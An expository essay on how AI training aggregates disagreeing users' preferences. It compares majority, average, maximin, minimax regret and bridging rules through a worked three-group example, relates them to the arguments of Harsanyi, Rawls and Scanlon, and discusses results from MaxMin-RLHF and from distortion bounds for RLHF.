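# Aiming AI outputs at broad acceptability instead of majority preference

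## The possible targets and how they differ

Broad acceptability is a standard for choosing what an AI system should tell people who disagree. An answer meets the standard when every relevant group approves of it highly. High overall approval is not enough, because a large group's approval can outweigh a small group's disapproval. Developers could instead aim for the answer that most users prefer, the answer with the highest average approval, or the answer with the highest approval from its least satisfied group. These targets can lead to different answers only when users disagree. In that case, a developer who trains one model for everyone is choosing among them, deliberately or by default.

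Some developers already state this aim without setting a rule for meeting it. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, calls for Claude to be seen as fair "by people across the political spectrum". Where full neutrality isn't possible, the company aims for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders" can feel reasonably comfortable with. The document does not specify how wide a swath has to be or how much discomfort is acceptable for people outside it.

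Disagreement about AI answers extends to everyday requests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. The researchers had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose among answers that expressed different values, and found that preferences varied widely within every country. Without information about which reply the user wants, a model has to lean one way, mix the two, or stay vague, and each option pleases some users more than others.

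### How training settles disagreement

Developers settle many of these conflicts during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Annotators read a prompt with two possible answers and mark the one they prefer. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score r. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the predicted chance that an annotator prefers answer y to answer y′ is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

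The formula gives each answer one score, regardless of who compared the answers. It treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when annotators want different things, fitting the scores "becomes a form of preference aggregation", in effect an election. They also find that the voting rule is Borda count when comparisons are unlimited and each answer's score can be chosen freely. The reward model then ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative.

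This rule can overturn a majority. Suppose 51% of annotators rank answer P over Q over R, while 49% rank Q over R over P. P beats each rival with 51% of the vote. Q loses narrowly to P but beats R unanimously, so its Borda score is 0.745 against 0.51 for P, and the reward model scores Q highest. Many developers, however, reduce the annotators' labels to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, that step turns the procedure into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, so P comes first.

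Real reward models don't fit this description exactly. One function has to score every answer to every prompt, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a function can rank two answers in the wrong order even when all annotators agree on which is better. Later training can also turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often the trained model gives each answer.

### Three groups and three answers

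An example with made-up numbers shows how the targets differ. Groups A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a system's users, and the system can give one of three answers, X, Y or Z. Each group's approval of an answer is a number from 0 to 1. Ordinary surveys can provide such numbers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they approved of an AI answer and converted their five-point responses to numbers from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree".

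| Answer | Group A (50%) | Group B (30%) | Group C (20%) | Average approval | Lowest approval | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.705 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.655 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.405 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

**Majority choice** is the answer that more than half of users prefer to each alternative. Groups A and B both like X best, so X wins every contest with 80% of the vote. Group C's approval of X could fall from 0.10 to zero without changing the result. Sometimes there is no majority choice, because different majorities can prefer a first answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In this example, an idealized reward model also ranks X first. If everyone in a group ranks the answers as the group's scores do, the Borda scores are 0.80 for X, 0.50 for Y and 0.20 for Z. Halpern and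 colleagues describe Borda as a rule that tends to favor compromise answers, which is fair for the case of P, Q and R. But Borda counts how often an answer wins and ignores by how much, so X still wins here despite group C's low approval.

**Average approval** is the mean of all users' scores, so each group counts in proportion to its size. X averages 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.705, the highest of the three. Unlike majority choice, the average reflects how strongly people feel, but it does not reflect how approval is spread. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, an answer worth 2 to everyone ties with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest.

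**Maximin** picks the answer with the highest approval from its least satisfied group. The lowest approval is 0.10 for X, 0.30 for Y and 0.35 for Z, so Z wins. Compared with Y, Z raises approval by 0.05 in group C, a fifth of users, but lowers it by 0.40 in group A, half of users, and by 0.20 in group B. Maximin would still pick Z if group C gained only 0.01. Moral philosophers disagree about whether anyone could justify such a trade to group A.

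**Minimax regret** picks the answer that makes the largest regret of any group as small as possible. A group's regret is its approval of the answer it likes best minus its approval of the answer it gets. Under X, groups A and B have no regret and C has 0.25. Under Y, A's regret is 0.15 and the other two have 0.05 each. Under Z, A's regret is 0.55. The rule picks Y, which is no group's first choice.

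An instruction to "minimize the worst dissatisfaction" is therefore ambiguous. It selects Z if dissatisfaction means low approval (maximin), and Y if it means falling short of what a group could have had (minimax regret). Group C is unhappy with every option, so maximin gives priority to C even when C has almost nothing left to gain. Minimax regret does not, because C loses little under Y when even its favorite scores only 0.35. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which covers techniques that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, includes training methods of both kinds. MinMax-DPO minimizes the maximum regret across subgroups, and GRPO minimizes the loss of the worst-case group. Either method could be described as one that "protects the worst-off group."

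**Bridging** means ranking items by the approval they get from people who usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) contrasts it with the usual ranking on social media, which promotes whatever draws clicks, likes and comments. The goal is to build understanding and trust across divides, which the paper says does not mean making everyone believe the same things. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) gives perhaps the simplest formula, which ranks each statement by its agreement rate in the group that agrees with it least. This is maximin applied to agreement rates. If the scores in the table stand for such rates and A, B and C are the opposing groups, Z wins again.

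The bridging answer depends on which groups usually oppose each other. Suppose instead that B and C usually side with each other against A. Their pooled approval is 0.46 for X, 0.51 for Y and 0.41 for Z. The lower of the two camps' figures is now 0.46 for X, 0.51 for Y and 0.40 for Z, so the bridging answer is Y.

Another way to treat opposing groups alike is to aim for equal approval, but equality alone is a poor target. An answer that every group rates at 0.20 is perfectly equal, yet every group would prefer Z. Such answers are not on the **Pareto frontier**, the set of options that cannot be changed to please one group more without pleasing another less. X, Y and Z are all on the frontier, since moving between any two of them lowers some group's approval, so a further criterion is needed to choose among them. Stray and colleagues propose **maximum equal approval**, the point on the frontier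 where opposing sides' approval is closest to equal. If inequality is measured by the gap between the most and least approving groups, the gaps for X, Y and Z are 0.85, 0.50 and 0.10, so this target selects Z.

None of the three answers is broadly acceptable in any ordinary sense. Z comes first under maximin and equal approval even though no group rates it above 0.45. Each rule picks the best available answer by its own measure, so a developer who wants high approval from every group also has to check the winner's scores.

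### Who counts, what the scores mean, and what is on offer

To apply any of these rules, someone has to decide which divisions among users matter. Pooling B and C changed the bridging answer, and it also switches the minimax regret choice from Y to X, because X's largest regret is then only 0.05, against 0.15 for Y. Average approval has the advantage of staying the same however the groups are drawn (0.705 for X), but only because it ignores groups altogether.

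Dividing people into finer groups can exclude statements that bridge the main conflict. Konya and colleagues, who worked with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, found that their formula could discard such a statement just because a model predicted, perhaps wrongly, low agreement in one subgroup by age, gender or religiosity. They added a second measure to keep these statements. Coarse groups can hide a model's errors. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two figures misrepresents both groups but still matches the overall 50–50 split.

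Groups also overlap, since a user can be young, rural and religious at once. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that treating every combination of K groups separately can create up to 2^K learning problems, or 1,024 for ten groups. Often the data don't identify groups at all. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists annotators' identities among the information that is often missing in practice, though even maximizing average reward may require it. Stray and colleagues asked people for their position on the particular issue instead of using party labels, so someone could agree with one side on guns and the other on immigration.

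The rules also differ in what they assume about the scores. Majority choice uses only each person's ranking. Maximin compares levels of approval between people, so it is sensitive to how generously each group marks. If group C marks harshly and every one of its scores should be 0.20 higher, the lowest approvals become 0.30 for X, 0.50 for Y and 0.40 for Z, and maximin picks Y. The average and minimax regret choices don't change, because those rules depend on differences between scores. They are sensitive instead to how much feeling a point of approval expresses in each group. If a point from C expresses 2.5 times as much feeling as a point from A or B, the average favors Y over X, by 0.745 to 0.735. A survey scale can't show which of these interpretations of C's scores is right.

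Ordinary RLHF data make this harder because a comparison records which answer an annotator preferred but not by how much. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same 50–50 result as one split evenly between two passionate camps. A developer with such data cannot aim at an egalitarian target. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the types of voters, so the obstacle lies more in how companies collect data than in the mathematics.

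The choice under minimax regret can also depend on which other answers are available. Suppose there is a fourth answer, V, written entirely to group C's taste, with approval of 0.10 from A, 0.10 from B and 0.90 from C. No rule described here selects V, but adding it raises C's best available score from 0.35 to 0.90, which increases C's regret under the other answers. The largest regret becomes 0.80 for X, 0.60 for Y and 0.55 for Z, so minimax regret now selects Z instead of Y. The choices under maximin and the average do not change. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), a study of how to learn stakeholders' values, raises the related problem that a bound on regret for one set of options does not generally carry over to another. The authors prefer to estimate each stakeholder's underlying preferences, which they can reuse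 when the options change.

RLHF has its own version of the problem, because adding near-copies of one answer to the comparisons can change the rewards of the others.

The larger worry is that models may never generate the answers some groups would prefer. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. They then looked at sets of four answers, about the most that annotators usually see. On average across the models, only 15% of sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security first. When the researchers told a model to write four answers expressing diverse values, those figures rose to 60% and 53%. An aggregation rule can select only from the answers it is given, so much of what looks like an unavoidable sacrifice by one group may come from too narrow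 a range of candidate answers.

### One shared answer or a different answer for each user

A system that knows who is asking can avoid some of these tradeoffs. It could give X to groups A and B and Z to group C. Every group then gets its favorite, so regret falls to zero, and average approval rises to 0.755, higher than with any single answer. Group C still approves at only 0.35, because it likes none of the options and personalization doesn't add better ones.

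The companies already do some of this. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, concedes that no single set of behaviors is likely to suit everyone and presents personalization as part of the response. It also calls a model's defaults "powerful". OpenAI leaves for future work the possibility of offering several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective.

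The case against relying on personalization is mainly about its effect on users over time. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think. Stray and colleagues prefer one source that everyone trusts to several conflicting sources, each trusted by one hostile camp, though they do not want every AI system to be neutral. The argument is strong for political questions but weak for many others. Giving a grieving believer a religious reply does not harm a secular user, and it is hard to see why both should have to receive the same reply.

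Other ways of handling disagreement fall between a single compromise and a separate answer for each person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguished three: an "Overton" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, a "steerable" model faithfully takes on a particular perspective, and a "distributional" model gives different answers as often as a target population would. Wu and Bodhwani stress that representing the range of people's preferences is a different goal from finding one broadly acceptable response. In the example, a distributional system that drew on each group's favorite would give X in 80% of conversations and Z in 20%, so Group C's expected approval would be 0.15, half of what it gets from Y.

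Some outputs have to be the same text for everyone, such as a statement that a divided group issues in its own name or a public note under a social media post.

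## Harsanyi, Rawls and Scanlon on whether the worst-off should decide

When one text must serve everyone, a developer may have to choose between a small improvement for the least satisfied group and a larger one for everybody else. Economists and moral philosophers have argued about such choices since the 1950s. The economist John Harsanyi defended maximizing average welfare, while the philosopher John Rawls argued that a society's institutions should favor its worst-off members. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked who has the strongest reason to object. All three were writing about matters like income, medical care and rights, and their arguments don't automatically apply to approval of an AI answer.

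### Harsanyi's two arguments for the average

According to Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), Harsanyi's 1953 paper sketched the impartial-observer argument in a few lines. An observer compares two ways of arranging a society of n people. She does not know which person she will be, and assumes a 1/n chance of being each. She follows expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. If the people's utilities under an arrangement are u₁ to uₙ, she values it at their average, (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n.

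The observer has to take on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) gave the example of a dormitory menu with a lot of fish, which the observer should judge by whether the students like fish.

Harsanyi's observer also has to treat luck in who she turns out to be as equivalent to luck in what happens to that person. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine, there is only one dose, and the observer has an even chance of being either of them. Ann could get the dose for certain, or a coin toss could decide who gets it. The observer's chance of treatment is 50% either way, so she is indifferent, though many people would think the coin toss fairer to Bob. Grant, Kajii and colleagues showed that an observer who is indifferent in this way must ignore both fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk.

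Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem does not use the observer. It assumes that expected utility theory applies both to what is better for each person and to what is morally better. It also assumes ex-ante Pareto, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) shows how addition follows from these premises. Ann likes apples best, Bob likes strawberries best, and both like coconuts least. In a shared gamble, a coin toss gives either both of them their favorite fruit or both a coconut. In a split gamble, it gives one of them their favorite fruit and the other a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of their favorite fruit in both gambles, so by ex-ante Pareto the gambles are equally good. If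 two coconuts have a value of zero, half the value of pleasing both people equals half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob, so the value of pleasing both is the sum of the other two values. The theorem allows different weights for different people, but a further premise of impartiality makes the weights equal.

Someone who cares about equality could reject the argument's claim that the gambles are equally good, because only the shared gamble always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite philosophers who accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but not for gambles.

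The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept. The theorem adds up utilities, which come from choices between gambles and need not be proportional to well-being. If a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with five units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while a person with ten and a person with none have a total of about 3.2. Total well-being is ten in both cases, but the theorem ranks the equal division higher. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The same square-root function makes people cautious, since it makes five units for certain better than an even chance of ten or nothing. So the theorem links how much priority the worse-off are owed with how cautious people should be about risk, and it leads to average well-being only if people should be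 neutral about risk to their own well-being.

### Rawls's case for the worst-off and Harsanyi's reply

Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing who they were. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), representatives of a society's members choose principles for its main institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their talents, wealth, social position and moral beliefs. Harsanyi's version has one observer making a judgment, while Rawls's is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls a "general agreement" among members of an ongoing society.

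Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would first secure equal basic liberties for all. They would then allow social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to everyone on fair terms and the inequalities most benefit the least advantaged. Rawls called this last condition the difference principle. It applies maximin to "primary goods" such as income and wealth, which people need whatever their plans in life.

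The book gives three features of the choice that make maximin reasonable. The parties have no basis for estimating probabilities. They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures. The alternatives could leave them with a life they could hardly accept, and the agreement binds them permanently.

Harsanyi replied that maximin is an irrational way to face risk, since a person who followed it consistently could never cross a street. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin rules it out, however unlikely a crash is and however good the job.

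Harsanyi also denied that the parties in Rawls's original position could avoid using probabilities. If someone can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins and getting $100 if the candidate loses, they act as if the result they pick has at least a 50% chance. Similarly, someone who follows maximin, choosing the option with the best worst outcome, acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain. Harsanyi saw no justification for giving it such a high probability, whereas he thought that assuming an equal chance of being anyone expressed equal concern for everyone.

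The job example would refute maximin as a rule for everyday gambles, but Rawls defended maximin only under special conditions. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) went further, calling maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things". Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, similarly argues that the two disagree about moral ideals. On this reading, whether to allow probabilities behind the veil is a moral question that decision theory can't settle.

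Harsanyi uses a medical example to challenge the difference principle as a moral principle. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug. Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's institutions and not for a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi countered that a health service faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* notes that Rawls set aside disability, so the example stretches his theory beyond its intended cases. But Harsanyi is right that scale alone cannot explain why a tiny gain to one person should outweigh a large loss to another.

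Harsanyi conceded that the two theories agree in most situations, and that maximin can be a useful approximation in areas such as taxation.

### What people choose for an AI behind a veil

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, applied the veil of ignorance to AI by asking what principles people would choose for it if they did not know who they were or what they believed. Gabriel expected them to demand safety and probably some human control. More tentatively, Gabriel suggested that they would oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this view would require an AI system to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned with human values.

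Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested part of this idea. The team, mostly from DeepMind and including Gabriel, recruited 2,508 people across five online studies and analyzed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Participants harvested trees in groups of four, with fields ranging from sparse to dense, and expected a bonus that grew with their harvest. They chose a principle for an AI assistant, either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible. The assistant collected more in the dense fields, so maximizing the total meant helping players who were already ahead. Some participants chose behind a veil, before learning which field they had, while the others already knew.

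In four of the five studies, the veil made people more likely to choose the principle that helps the disadvantaged. The two largest studies, with 890 and 891 recruits, had odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a 50% chance of choosing the principle to about 72%. The two smaller studies that found an effect had odds ratios of 9.3 and 4.5, with wide margins of error.

The researchers then gave each participant a new, randomly chosen field and asked what they would choose in another, hypothetical round. In one of the large studies, some participants had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now gain by switching. Of these, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Among people who had chosen to maximize the harvest, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%. Rawls had expected people to keep supporting principles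 they chose behind the veil, and these results fit that expectation for helping the disadvantaged but not for maximizing the harvest.

Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to fairness. In their first study, mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% or less for political orientation. However, participants gave those explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons. In another study, the veil increased support for helping the disadvantaged even when the researchers told participants that the other players were bots. It would be odd to make that choice out of fairness to bots, and a wish to protect oneself against a bad field would explain it at least as well.

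The wording also mattered. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results, they found no significant effect of the veil on choices. The participants were UK residents playing for a bonus of at most £1.50, and they chose between only two principles. Earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues, cited by Weidinger and colleagues, found support for a mixed rule that guarantees everyone a minimum and then raises the total. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) found that the veil made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. So the veil doesn't reliably favor the worst-off, and its effect depends on what is at stake and which options people see.

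### Leximin and the comparisons each rule needs

Maximin has a technical flaw that its defenders usually repair. It ranks two societies as equal if the worst-off person has 2 units of well-being in both, even if everyone else has 5 in one and 9 in the other. **Leximin** breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. Sen described this rule in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), and Rawls adopted it for cases where maximin was not enough.

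Economists later identified conditions that leave leximin as the only possible rule. Sen had proposed an equity condition under which someone who is worse off than another person at every level of income should get more income. Hammond (1976), in *Equity, Arrow's Conditions, and Rawls' Difference Principle*, used a broader condition. It applies when two people's interests conflict, nobody else is affected, and one of the two is worse off whichever option society chooses. The option that person prefers must then be at least as good as the other. Any complete and consistent ranking that meets this condition is leximin, provided that it also ignores people's names and counts a change as an improvement if it helps someone and hurts no one.

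Hammond's equity condition concerns only two people at a time, but it can override the interests of any number of better-off people. Suppose three people could have well-being of (1, 9, 9) or (2, 3, 3). Hammond's condition implies that (1.4, 3, 9) is at least as good as (1, 9, 9), because only the first two people are affected and the first is worse off in both. It likewise implies that (1.8, 3, 3) is at least as good as (1.4, 3, 9). Moving from there to (2, 3, 3) helps one person and hurts nobody, so (2, 3, 3) must be better than (1, 9, 9). The same conclusion would follow with a thousand well-off people, by applying the condition a thousand times. Someone who finds that conclusion unacceptable has to reject Hammond's condition, even in conflicts between two people.

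D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, linked the choice of rule to the comparisons possible between people. Leximin, like maximin, compares levels ("Ann is worse off than Bob"), while the average compares gains and losses ("Ann gains more than Bob loses"). If only levels are comparable, impartiality and a few other mild conditions lead to leximin. If only gains and losses are comparable, similar conditions lead to the sum, which ranks options for a fixed group the same way the average does.

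For example, suppose one option gives Ann 1 and Bob 9, and a second gives Ann 4 and Bob 5. The first has the higher sum, 10 to 9. Taking the square root of every number leaves all comparisons of level unchanged, but the second option now has the higher sum, about 4.2 to 4. Leximin chooses the second option on both scales. Adding the same amount to all of one person's numbers doesn't change which option has the higher sum, but it can change leximin's choice, as it changed maximin's in the case of group C.

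Rawls doubted that comparisons of utility between people were sound enough to define justice. Harsanyi answered that everyone makes them daily, for instance when they decide which friend would enjoy a present more.

### Scanlon and the strongest complaint

Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a way to protect individuals without giving the worst-off absolute priority. It holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, assuming everyone is looking for principles that others could also accept. A principle can reasonably be rejected if one person's objection to it is stronger than any individual's objection to some alternative.

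For Scanlon, complaints belong to individuals, and many small ones do not add up to a large one. In his best-known example, an accident at a television station leaves a worker, Jones, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that the station should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint comparable to his. Maximizing average welfare would instead favor continuing the broadcast if there were enough viewers.

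The test also differs from maximin because the strength of a complaint depends partly on how much a person stands to lose. In Harsanyi's antibiotic case, the otherwise healthy patient would lose decades of life and the cancer patient a few months, so the healthy patient probably has the stronger complaint. In this respect the test resembles minimax regret, which selected the compromise answer Y in the earlier example with three groups. But being badly off already or being treated unfairly can also strengthen a complaint, and Scanlon did not offer a formula for a complaint's strength.

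Refusing to add up complaints is a problem when one person would lose slightly more than each of a million others, because that person's complaint is the strongest and so prevails. Scanlon lets the number of people on each side break ties between equally serious claims, but this doesn't help when one claim is slightly stronger.

### Agreement for different reasons

Rawls later took up a different problem in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He accepted that people in a free society will go on holding conflicting religious and moral views, and asked how its institutions could keep their support. His answer was an **overlapping consensus**, in which people endorse the same political principles for different reasons. A religious believer might support freedom of conscience because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not judge beliefs.

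An overlapping consensus is more demanding than a truce or a bargain. Each side has to support the principles on moral grounds, and keep supporting them even if it becomes powerful enough to impose its own view. Rawls also did not want philosophers to find the principles by surveying existing views and looking for a compromise between them. Only reasonable views count, meaning those held by people willing to live with others on fair terms, so a group that wants to suppress its rivals cannot veto the principles.

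Helping the worst-off and securing this kind of agreement can require different policies. Gabriel suggests human rights as a possible basis for a worldwide consensus on AI, but notes that rights against harm have much wider support than rights to goods and services. Suppose a company could use its spare computing capacity to offer free medical advice in the poorest countries. A principle that puts the worst-off first would favor this even if many people rejected the principle. An overlapping consensus might require only that the company's systems harm nobody. Rawls did not count the difference principle among the essentials of a constitution, partly because people disagree so much about what it requires.

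The people who object most to an answer about religion may be wealthy and secure. Taking their objections seriously could make an AI system more acceptable across worldviews without helping the worst-off.

Existing statements of AI ethics are weak evidence of a consensus. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that converged on values such as fairness and privacy but differed on what those values meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

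### From shares of goods to approval of answers

Rawls's argument for maximin is much weaker when applied to approval instead of primary goods. A developer can often estimate how many users belong to each group, and therefore the probability of being in each one. Users also care whether an answer is excellent or just passable, and a disappointing reply about tax policy does not leave anyone with an unacceptable life. The argument is stronger where an answer could do serious harm, such as advice to someone considering suicide. Even there, the reason to prioritize the person at risk is the danger they face, which their approval score may not reflect.

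Low approval is also a poor guide to who is badly off. Gabriel cites Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may learn to expect little. They might give a mediocre answer a good score while more privileged users rate a better one poorly. Maximin applied to those scores would favor the privileged.

Harsanyi's argument does not support averaging approval scores either. The utilities in his theorems measure how much outcomes matter to people, as shown by the risks they would take, which a survey scale does not measure. When people approve of an answer that others will read, they are also partly expressing a preference about what others should hear. Gabriel warns that automatically counting preferences about other people's conduct can restrict those people's freedom, and that some preferences are malicious. Harsanyi later excluded preferences based on sadism, envy and resentment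 from the moral calculation.

Of these theories, Scanlon's deals most directly with unreasonable objections. Some parents believe vaccines cause autism, and an accurate answer may anger them. They have no reasonable complaint against a rule that AI systems should report the evidence accurately, because other parents depend on that rule to protect their children. A small religious group has a much better complaint if an answer misdescribes its practices, even if its members give the answer a fairly high score. But someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and a developer could use that power to dismiss inconvenient ones.

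Overlapping consensus comes closest to the idea of broad acceptability, but Rawls applied it to basic political principles, not to individual statements. The nearest equivalent for AI is agreement on the rules a system follows when it answers. A user might dislike an answer about abortion and still endorse the rule behind it, such as a rule that the system should describe each side in terms its supporters would accept. Approval scores for single answers would not measure that endorsement. To find out whether a consensus exists, a developer would have to ask people about the rule both before and after they see the answers it produces.

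## MaxMin-RLHF: training on the least satisfied group

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what that model learns when annotators belong to groups with different tastes. For any pair of answers, the best-fitting prediction is the average of the groups' choice rates, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to a group that picks answer P over answer Q 90% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that picks P 10% of the time. The model learns that P wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons, which is true of neither group. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 74% corresponds to a lead of about 1.05 points for P. A model fitted to the larger group alone would give P a lead of 2.2 points, and one fitted to the smaller group would give Q a lead of 2.2 points.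 Later training steers the answers toward P for everyone.

To measure how training a single reward model affects a minority, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, then trained a reward model on various mixtures of their comparisons. With equal numbers from each group, the model predicted the second group's choices with an accuracy of 0.704. That accuracy fell to 0.488 when the first group outnumbered the second by 2:1, and to 0.42 at 10:1, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Accuracy on the first group's choices rose only from 0.668 to 0.716.

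These results don't necessarily contradict Halpern and colleagues' view that Borda count, the rule behind pooled training, tends to favor compromise. Borda can select a compromise only if the candidates include one, and with just two answers it is the same as majority rule.

### Pooled training and the average user

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) showed that pooled training doesn't guarantee high average utility, even if a developer is willing to accept poor results for a minority. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a trained model gives each possible answer. A method's **distortion** is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the average utility that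 was possible.

In the model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A user prefers y to y′ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(y) − u(y′))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to that user's own utilities u. The parameter β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. Users choose at random when β is zero and almost always pick the answer with higher utility when β is very large.

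Comparisons lose information because the probability of choosing an answer doesn't rise in proportion to how strongly a user prefers it. Suppose β = 5 and one answer has a utility of 1 for 20% of users and 0 for the rest, while every other answer has a utility of 0.1 for the remaining 80% and 0 for the 20%. The first answer has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others. The 20% choose it over a rival 99.3% of the time, and the 80% choose it 37.8% of the time, so overall it wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 50% of comparisons. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but the rate at which they choose their preferred answer is only about four times as far from 50%. If each user makes a single comparison, every pair of answers looks evenly matched, and no amount of such data would reveal that one answer has 2.5 times the average utility of the others.

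Gölz and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers. D is about 2.5 at β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. One existing method achieves exactly this bound. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does without reward scores and looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons.

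RLHF does worse. If training may move the model any distance from its starting point, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at most D², or about 6.4 at β = 5, and for large β it is at least roughly β, twice the optimum. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

The proof of the exponential loss uses three answers, a, b and c. Almost everyone likes c best, gets a little from a and gets nothing from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c. Both a and b usually lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because the minority always votes for it, so b gets the higher reward. The original model hardly ever produces c, and the penalty stops training from changing that, so training shifts the model toward b instead of a. At β = 10, a minority of 2 in 10,000 users is enough to cause this, even though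 a is then about 500 times as useful as b to the average user.

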